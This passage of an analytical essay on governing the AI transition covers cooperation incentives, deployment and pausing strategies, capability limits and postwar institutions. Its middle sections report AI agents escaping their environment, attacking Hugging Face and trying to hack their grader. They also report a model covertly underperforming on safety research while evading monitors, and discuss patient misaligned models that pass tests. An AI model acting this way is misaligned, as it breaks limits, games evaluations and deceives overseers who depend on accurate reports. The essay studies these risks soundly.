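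### Pressure towards a shared gain

In his May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler returns to the problem of distrust. He argues that one country can pressure another towards an arrangement that benefits both. In his example, each country chooses between cooperating on defensive security and trying to dominate the other. Each cell below shows country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
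|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | Uncertain for both, perhaps anywhere from −100 to 100 |

Drexler says governments overlook the top-left cell because they don't believe that defensive security is feasible. AI might make it feasible by designing weapons that are useful only for defence, and ways for each side to check what the other has built without learning all its secrets. He identifies three obstacles to defensive security: ignorance of the possibility, military institutions organised around winning, and fear that the other side will exploit any concession.

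A country that understood the possibility first could apply diplomatic pressure, publish its analysis for the other side's experts to examine, and issue warnings. Drexler takes the distinction between warnings and threats from the conflict theorist Thomas Schelling. A country that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, because everyone expects it to do so anyway. Saying it will launch nuclear weapons to protect an ally is a threat, and its rival may doubt that it would accept the consequences. Drexler thinks a warning that an AI arms race could destroy both countries would be more credible and less provocative than a threat.

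His plan also gives military institutions a reason to cooperate. Governments would redirect the arms race rather than end it, so weapons manufacturers and intelligence agencies would have plenty of work building defences and inspecting the other side's.

But with his numbers, knowing that cooperation is possible wouldn't be enough. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by cooperating but has some chance of avoiding that loss by seeking domination too. The countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to both seeking domination.

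Inspections could solve it. Suppose that catching a cheater in time returns both countries to an arms race, which is worth 0 on average if the outcomes of 100 and −100 are equally likely. A cheater with a 5% chance of being caught then expects 95, the same as an honest country, so any higher chance makes honesty the better choice. This requirement is low because domination is worth barely more than cooperation in Drexler's payoffs, and he admits that they may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If leaders valued domination at 200, an arms race with even odds would be worth 50 on average, and inspectors would need a better than 70% chance of catching a cheater.

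The pressure could bring on a last scramble. Drexler says that if a country understands mutual security and still rejects it, its refusal suggests hostile intentions, and its rival would naturally step up military preparations. But the country might refuse because it doubts that the inspections would work. The rival could mistake those doubts for aggression and step up its preparations, which the country could then mistake for a plan to attack.

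### What pictures of the future do to people

Psychologists have tested whether imagining a better society makes people want to change their own. *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people who wrote about their own utopia were afterwards less satisfied with their current society and more willing to act to change it. But people who thought about the present first and utopia second became less motivated.

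The kind of society people imagined also mattered, and the result is awkward for Drexler. Fernando and colleagues asked some people to imagine a green society with enough for everyone, and others to imagine a society in which advanced technology satisfied people's desires. The green society motivated those who liked it, but the high-tech society didn't motivate even those who liked it. This may be because people think technology is already taking them to such a society, or that only experts can build it.

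The prospect of a kinder society may motivate people more than the prospect of a richer one. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies that asked 595 people to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as the legalisation of marijuana. According to the review by Fernando and colleagues, research of this kind found that only the expectation of a more caring and moral society consistently made people more willing to support change.

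Later work has been less encouraging about the effect of imagination itself. The original experiments in four studies on economic inequality, climate change and gun laws had found few significant effects, so Lizzio‐Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *What could be?*. Among the 509 people who had imagined a better future, those who pictured a fairer and achievable one were more willing to act. But they may have pictured it that way because they were already committed to change.

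*From imagination to activism* (Bleh, Masson and colleagues, 2024) followed 169 people who attended a German climate camp. Becoming better able to picture a just society had almost no direct correlation with becoming more willing to make sacrifices for the cause (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). The link was indirect. People who could picture the society more clearly also identified more strongly with the climate movement, and those who did became more willing to act. This mechanism could do harm between rival countries, since a vivid picture of abundance might strengthen people's loyalty to the country they expect to deliver it.

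Government policy shows signs of this. Researchers use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of the future that technology will bring. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but each described its own national version of the future. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that these pictures reinforce themselves, because governments that have invested in a promised future need to see returns. They call this a "lock-in" effect, though they don't mean one lasting centuries.

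It is hard to know how much pictures of abundance affect what happens later. A government that already wants to lead the world in AI has good reason to publish a picture in which its leadership makes everyone rich. *Between temporalities imaginaries and imagination a framework for analysing futures* cautions that studying images of the future can't establish a direct causal link to later events. The Marshall Plan and Bretton Woods are more promising examples of shared prosperity as a guide to policy, but the Second World War had largely settled who was strongest by the time governments agreed on them.

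### The Long Boom

The Long Boom was a deliberate attempt to spread a picture of abundance. In July 1997, the technology magazine *Wired* published a cover story by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden that described 25 years of prosperity, freedom and environmental improvement. Schwartz and Leyden hoped that an optimistic scenario would inspire people who might otherwise become short-sighted and selfish, as Karpf recounts in *The Curse of the Long Boom*. The story became a book that appeared in several languages, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom* called its vision "compelling and achievable".

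Schwartz and Leyden got some of the technology right. They expected Intel to make a billion-transistor chip around 2010, but *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) reports that it did so in 2005. They were much less successful with politics. They thought growth would make China more democratic, Russia would stop frightening the West, and Americans would become more generous to those left behind. They also listed ten developments that could spoil the boom, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy and a pandemic.

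Leyden wrote in 2022 that all ten spoilers had happened in some form, but that the main story had still come true. He cited the growth of the internet from 25 million users to 4 billion, and of China's economy from less than $1 trillion to $15 trillion. Karpf, who teaches the history of the digital future, replies that people who reinterpret their predictions to make them right never learn anything. He notes that the original article hardly discussed how likely the spoilers were or how to prevent them. In his view, the optimism also distracted people from questions such as how to tax the new wealth, while a few companies took most of it.

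China's growth bears most directly on Drexler's argument. It made hundreds of millions of people much richer, and Americans gained from the trade too, yet the Chinese and American governments became rivals. Drexler could answer that this growth came in yearly steps, so nobody faced a single choice about all of it. The growth forecast in The Long Boom was also modest by his standards. At 4% to 6% a year, output would have multiplied by 2.2 to 3.2 over 20 years, and a grab would still have been worthwhile if its chance of failure was below about 34% to 43%. The Long Boom is therefore a poor test of what a thousandfold gain would do, but it shows that people can foresee the technology and still fail to prepare for the politics.

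In a 2025 newsletter, Karpf objects more generally to futurists who assume that everything turned out well and then work backwards. He argues that they can always invent a story in which today's troubles led to a happy ending, so this doesn't help anyone decide what to do now. Backward induction avoids this problem because it includes the branches that end badly. Pictures of abundance, including those AI developers publish, usually show only one branch.

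### Whether expected gains make people cooperate

There is little evidence on the central claim. No survey or experiment has yet shown that people become more willing to cooperate with a rival country when they expect AI to bring enormous gains.

Some surveys come close to testing this view. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a risk, and whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Such surveys can show whether people who see AI as an opportunity are also more supportive of cooperation, but not whether the first attitude causes the second.

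In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of American adults said it was very or extremely important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, while 22% said it was of little or no importance. Pew also found that 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, an expectation at odds with a picture of shared abundance.

Public support might not be enough. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) reports strong survey support for sharing wealth between countries, even in rich countries that would have to pay. Six in ten respondents in the United States and four Western European countries preferred a political programme that included a costly global climate scheme. Yet policymakers in rich countries rarely propose such policies.

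Some relevant experiments are under way or planned. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) registers a trial with 1,500 participants, some of whom would watch a video on how technology can raise productivity and wages. It measures support for redistribution and regulation at home, but not for cooperation abroad. Another registered experiment, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, does measure support for global cooperation on AI. A better test of Drexler's idea would have officials from rival countries play out an AI crisis, with half of them first studying a credible forecast of thousandfold growth. The organisers could then see whether those officials shared more or tried to strike first.

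## Whether mistakes can be corrected or some decisions allow one attempt

The organisers of such an exercise could run it again if it went badly, but governments and AI companies may not get a second try at some of the real decisions. Popper's piecemeal method relies on people being able to undo a bad step, and so do most AI developers. People would have to get any permanent steps right the first time.

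### Release, watch and repair

OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. The company gives a limited group access to a system, fixes the problems that appear and then widens access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on hard problems for long periods, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access. The company concluded that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

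*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it once held back a model called GPT-2. At the time, OpenAI expected AGI to arrive in one jump and thought people could only practise for that moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can make each one safe by learning from the one before.

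Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects to learn from existing systems, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he thinks careful training, better ways of looking inside models, and a willingness to hold back suspicious ones can make the risks very small. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

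For this method to work all the way to superintelligence, five things must be true:

1. Serious faults appear in weaker systems before they appear in stronger ones.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. People survive the harm and can still withdraw or retrain the system.
4. The repair also works on the next, more capable system.
5. Developers have time to make the repair before that system arrives.

An incident in August 2026 met the first three conditions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier development. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They hurt nobody and did very little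 economic damage.

The incident is less reassuring about the last two conditions. It happened the month after OpenAI published its account of the July repairs, which either didn't cover these agents or didn't work on them. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

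### The first system that could take control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that trial and error will fail once an AI is able to take control from people. Developers can study and repair weaker systems, but the lessons may not carry over to the first system with that ability. If that system has the wrong aims, nobody will be able to repair it.

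Some writers compare correcting mistakes in the AI transition to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't physically reach after launch. Engineers can still send the probe new instructions, but only while it can receive them. In 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty command that overwrote the data it used to aim its antenna, and they never heard from it again.

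In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the institute's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that training sets billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and that nobody can tell from those numbers how the model would act in situations unlike its training. Developers also haven't managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues consider these problems far easier than the ones to come, and expect the hardest to appear only when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. They think people could probably survive other disasters that AI might cause, such as wars and economic collapse.

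The argument that developers get only one attempt depends on three premises. The first is that, at some level of capability, an AI system could prevent people from correcting it, even if other AI systems helped them. The second is that behaviour below that level is a poor guide to behaviour above it. The third is that developers are unlikely to get the system's aims right without first testing their methods above that level.

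The third premise doesn't follow from the other two, because people sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon although Apollo 10 had turned back about 15 kilometres above the surface. But engineers understood the physics of those last 15 kilometres very well, much better than anyone understands the aims of AI systems.

The second premise is a matter of degree. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their training method will fail on the first system able to take control. They use the method on nine weaker systems, and all nine behave well. If a method that will fail later has a 50% chance of failing visibly on each weaker system, those nine successes reduce the chance of a later failure to 0.2%. If it has only a 5% chance of failing visibly each time, they reduce it to 39%. If the fault can't appear until a system is strong enough to take control, the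 chance is still 50%.

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that there may be no sharp line between systems that can take control and systems that can't. An AI with a 1% chance of success might try, fail and give everyone a warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were evidently not waiting until they could win. But a more patient system would wait, and ordinary testing might not find it. Suppose 15 of 100 candidate models have bad aims, ten of them rash and five patient. Rejecting every model that misbehaves in tests removes the ten rash ones. The share with bad aims falls from 15% to under 6%, but all the bad models that remain are patient.

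### Whether repairs carry over

The evidence from 2026 on whether alignment training generalises is mixed. In May, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some of this training carries over to very different situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models almost stopped misbehaving in a test with fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. A developer who checked the repair only with the original test could therefore greatly overestimate how generally it had worked.

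Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in December. In the team's update on its priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement, not the result of one experiment, but the team can examine the models much more closely than outsiders.

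In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some work when researchers described it as safety research than when they described matching tasks as capabilities research. The model didn't tell the researchers it was doing so. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and said that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

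So the model may have had some decent reasons for its reluctance. But the finding still counts against the first two conditions for correction, because the fault appeared in the stronger model but not in the weaker one, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The fault could also slow repairs, since AI companies hope to use AI for much of their safety research.

All of these models were too weak to take control from people, so the results don't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first model that could. But they are a reason not to assume that a repair that works on one model will work on others.

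### What waiting is worth

If a step is irreversible, there may be a good reason to wait even when its expected value is positive. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't act on anything it later learns about the valley's worth. Waiting keeps the choice open until more is known, and economists call the value of doing so option value.

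Suppose a government is deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI system. The step can't be reversed, and it gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If the government waits until it learns the truth, it can go ahead in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. That is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

minus whatever the wait costs. Waiting is therefore better if it costs less than 40, which is the expected loss that it avoids.

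The government might wait and learn nothing, and would then face the same gamble as before. If it has a chance *r* of learning the truth, waiting is worth 20 + 40*r*, minus whatever is lost by waiting. If that loss is 10, waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is above one quarter.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down AI development. He thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

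A rival can make waiting a bad choice even when there is plenty to learn. Suppose waiting reduces the payoff by 10 and will certainly reveal the truth, but there is a chance *q* that a rival will take the choice away first and leave the government with nothing. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − *q*) − 10, which is more than the 20 from acting now only if *q* is below one half. If *q* is 40%, waiting is worth 26 and the government should wait. If *q* is 60%, waiting is worth 14 and it should act. The two cases differ only in *q*, since the system is just as likely to be dangerous and the government would learn just as much by waiting.

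What the rival does with its victory also matters:

| If the rival acts first | Value to the government | Waiting is better if the chance of this is below |
|---|---|---|
| The rival takes the same gamble and shares the gains and losses | 20 | 75% |
| The government is left with nothing | 0 | 50% |
| The rival keeps the gains, but failure hurts everyone equally | −40 | 30% |

Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI may think it matters little who builds it, and so may accept a fairly high chance of losing the race in order to wait. Someone who also fears what a rival would do with aligned AI will be less willing to wait. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

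Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

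In the example, an agreement that removed the risk of being overtaken would raise the value of waiting to 50 for every country. That is why Lifland puts so much effort into the negotiations. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he thinks a much shorter delay would achieve a great deal. They disagree about how quickly researchers can learn what they need to know and how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

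Companies can also wait a little without an agreement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will use the time mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

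Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI is six generations away from a dangerous level once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would give researchers 84 days, in which they might fix a known fault but would be very lucky to solve alignment.

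### Splitting one large decision into many

Staged limits are a more ambitious way to gain time. Developers would pause at each of several capability levels until they had met a safety condition, so nobody would have to decide about superintelligence all at once.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to cap AI's capabilities relative to people's and raise the cap as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check whether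 developers had crossed it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a reasonable description of a limit without a number. But OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop. Constantin reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants other companies to accept the same rules.

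Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

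Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two problems that Anthropic sees with limiting only the first stage. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which poses its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

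Models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that held for the leading companies under a limit, progress that now takes a year would still take only about 23 months. The margin of error is 16 to 34 months, and Ivanov isn't sure the result would apply to those companies.

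A company could also make its model's perplexity look worse than it should. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but companies might find subtler ones.

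Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that companies make but don't use. While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better ways to train models. If a company then broke the limit, or a rival stole the discoveries, capabilities could jump. They also think later training alone may be enough to turn one of today's models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could help build more capable AI without breaking the perplexity limit. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary limit gives people more time and a standard they can improve.

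Other limits would be harder to evade. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift most of their computing power away from making AI more capable, disclose how they use it, and have independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable would have to reduce that share substantially. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt this would be enough, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

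A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set fixed limits on the computation used in training, banning runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requiring approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Computation would be much easier to check than perplexity, but the treaty would require far more political agreement than exists today.

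Even well-enforced stages only partly answer Yudkowsky and Soares. Smaller steps would make the last system that people can control more like the first one they can't, so researchers could learn more from testing the earlier system. Researchers would also have time between steps. But at some stage developers would still build a system that could take control, and they might not know which stage it was. Häggström compares them to people driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little.

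A threshold based on monitoring would at least require developers to stop when they can no longer see what their systems are doing. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the poor work on safety research, so a strict version might already require the company to stop.

### Which decisions people could undo

Most decisions in the transition don't involve a system that could take control, and some of them are easy to reverse.

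| Decision | How hard it is to reverse | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Give a company's staff access to a new model | Reversible | Withdraw access |
| Replace a ministry's officials with AI | Costly to reverse | Hire and train officials while keeping services running |
| Publish a frontier model's weights | Irreversible | Delete every copy, including those that nobody knows about |

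A company can try the first kind of decision and see what happens, as OpenAI did in July. For the second kind, a government might begin with one office and keep its staff until it knows how well the AI works. The third kind deserves the most delay, because all the learning has to happen before the decision. But publishing a model's weights needs less caution if rivals have already published an equally capable model, because one more may do little extra harm.

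Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies this year can't take a drug that AI discovers next year. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Political opportunities can disappear too. OpenAI expects capabilities like those of its best models to spread to other developers and to open models, and thinks governments have only a limited time to establish safeguards before that happens. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer countries put off an agreement, the more likely chips are to spread beyond the reach of inspectors. If a government waits for more evidence before signing a treaty, the treaty might no longer be enforceable.

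A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. In the first year after a ministry switches to AI, it could probably hire back most of its old staff. After 20 years, many of them will have retired, and few younger people will have learned the work. The ministry could keep the decision reversible by paying some officials to keep practising. Because some people still knew how to navigate by the stars, the US Naval Academy was able to do something similar in 2015, when it went back to teaching students the skill in case they lost access to satellite navigation.

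## What the postwar settlements fixed, and for how long

In the spring of 1945, delegates from 50 countries spent nine weeks in San Francisco negotiating the Charter of the United Nations. They gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council, each with a veto, and those seats still exist. The delegates signed the Charter 20 days before the first test of an atomic bomb, which very few of them knew about.

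People who expect the AI transition to determine the long-run outcome can point to cases like this. If nine weeks of bargaining settled who would have a veto 81 years later, a few hurried years might settle much more. But governments in the 1940s made many other decisions just as hurriedly, and many of those didn't last.

### What makes a juncture critical

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period has to be short compared with the process that the choices set off. A decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the following year. The San Francisco conference easily passes this test, since it lasted nine weeks and the 81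 years since then are about 470 times as long.

Using the definition requires naming an outcome. The year 1945 was critical for membership of the Security Council, but much less so for the Swiss constitution. A juncture also doesn't have to produce change. If a country nearly replaces its constitution but keeps the old one, Capoccia and Kelemen still count the episode as a critical juncture, because it could have gone the other way.

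They also doubt that politics works like a Pólya urn, a model in which each draw adds one more ball of the color drawn, so that many small accidents add up. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. In practice, Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. A single ruler can have far more influence on the outcome than any one draw has in the model.

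Some lasting changes happen without a critical juncture, a short period in which people have unusual influence over the result. A cause can instead build slowly until it passes a threshold, which Capoccia and Kelemen call a tipping point. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in one role after another, may be a change of this kind, so anyone waiting for AI's equivalent of 1945 could miss it.

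An opportunity for change doesn't guarantee that anyone will build something new. Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen old constraints, from productive conditions, which shape the outcome while those constraints are loose. In Japan, defeat in 1945 was a permissive condition because it discredited the military and left the government unable to resist reform. A productive condition was the presence of an occupying army whose officers were willing to write a constitution. Defeat alone might have changed much less, since the Japanese cabinet's own draft kept most of the old constitution.

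### Why a winner might bind itself

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) argues that a country that has just won a major war can found institutions that limit its own power, rather than dominate other countries or withdraw. Weaker countries fear that the winner will exploit or abandon them. If the winner accepts rules that make both less likely, they may accept an order that suits the winner and keep supporting it after the winner's advantage has shrunk.

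A made-up example shows how a winner can gain more by binding itself to institutions than by dominating. Suppose a winner that dominates gets 80 points a decade for two decades, then 30 a decade for the next three, once its rivals recover. Its total is 250. A winner that binds itself gets only 60 a decade for the first two decades, but the institutions still secure it 50 a decade for the next three, after its power fades, for a total of 270.

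| What happens over 50 years | Total from dominating | Total from binding itself |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's power fades, but the institutions last | 250 | 270 |
| The winner's power fades and the institutions collapse | 250 | 210 |
| The winner's power never fades | 400 | 300 |

In Ikenberry's account, restraint benefits the winner only if it expects to grow weaker and expects the institutions to survive its decline. A government that thought superintelligence would keep it on top indefinitely would not have this reason for restraint.

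Ikenberry finds that the winners relied more on institutions with each settlement. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain and its allies agreed to consult one another about threats to the peace. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson wanted a League of Nations with much wider duties. Within a few years of 1945, the United States helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO.

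Ikenberry gives two reasons why the United States went furthest in 1945. It was far stronger than its partners, so it could offer them more restraint in exchange for their agreement. Its main partners were also democracies, or soon became so, and he thinks democracies can make more binding commitments. The historian Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, is less sure about that. He recalls how often nineteenth-century European statesmen complained that British governments, which depended on Parliament, couldn't commit their successors to anything.

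### What governments decided between 1944 and 1949

The table includes a plan that failed and two arrangements that their authors meant to be temporary.

| Decision | When | How long the negotiators had | What still holds | What has gone or never happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods agreements | July 1944 | Three weeks, after more than two years of drafting | The IMF and the World Bank | Fixed exchange rates, which ended between 1971 and 1973 |
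| UN Charter | April to June 1945 | Nine weeks, after seven weeks of talks among the great powers in 1944 | The five permanent seats and the veto | Armed forces at the Security Council's call |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | June to December 1946 | Six and a half months until the main vote | Nothing | The whole plan |
| Japanese constitution | February to November 1946 | About a week for the first American draft | The entire text | The strict reading of its ban on armed forces |
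| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | April to October 1947 | Under seven months | Its rules, as part of the World Trade Organization | The larger trade organisation it was meant to precede |
| Marshall Plan | June 1947 to April 1948 | Ten months | The OECD, which grew out of the body that coordinated the aid | The aid, which ended in the early 1950s |
| West German Basic Law | September 1948 to May 1949 | Eight months | The constitution, now for all of Germany | Its provisional status |

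Forty-four countries agreed at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to fix their currencies against the dollar, which the United States would exchange for gold at $35 an ounce. The IMF would lend to countries that ran short of reserves. The conference could be brief because British and American officials had started drafting plans in 1941 and 1942.

The Bretton Woods system worked as planned for less than 13 years. The main European countries didn't let people exchange their currencies freely until the end of 1958, and President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971 (Trachtenberg 2025, *The Rules-Based International Order*). John Maynard Keynes, one of the system's two main designers, had lost faith in it by March 1946, when he wrote an article urging Britain to stay out. Colleagues talked him out of publishing it.

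The Security Council's permanent membership has lasted much better, though it could easily have been different. In May 1942, President Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister that after the war the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China should police the world and disarm everybody else, including France. Three years later, France had a permanent seat, which it still holds.

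At San Francisco, smaller countries objected to the veto. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat it only by defeating the Charter, and tore up a copy. They gave in, and the amendment rule has protected the veto ever since. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block the veto's abolition.

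UN members enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965, but none of the new seats was permanent. The Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, although the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991.

The Japanese and German constitutions have lasted about four times as long as a typical national constitution. Japan has never amended its constitution. An amendment requires two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. The text still forbids Japan to maintain "war potential", but since 1954 the country has had a large military that its governments classify as self-defence forces. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times, but an unamendable clause protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system. Its drafters called it a "basic law" because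 they expected a reunited Germany to write a proper constitution, but at reunification in 1990 the East German states joined West Germany under the Basic Law instead.

The trade agreement was also a stopgap, meant to operate until a new International Trade Organization took over. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and governments used the stopgap for 47 years.

### Options that closed within months

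On 5 June 1947, the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help Europe recover if its countries drew up a joint plan. The offer was open to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister walked out of the first talks on 2 July. Czechoslovakia's government had agreed to attend the next conference, but Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow and they withdrew on 10 July. The Czech Republic joined the OECD in 1995.

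The window was even shorter in Japan. An Allied commission that included the Soviet Union and could have blocked constitutional changes was due to start work at the end of February 1946. This was one reason General Douglas MacArthur told his staff to draft a constitution in about a week.

The Baruch Plan is the most important of the failures, and the one writers on AI discuss most. In March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, by a group of American officials and scientists, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the policy to the UN, added punishments that no country could veto. On 14 June, he told the UN's atomic energy commission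 that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

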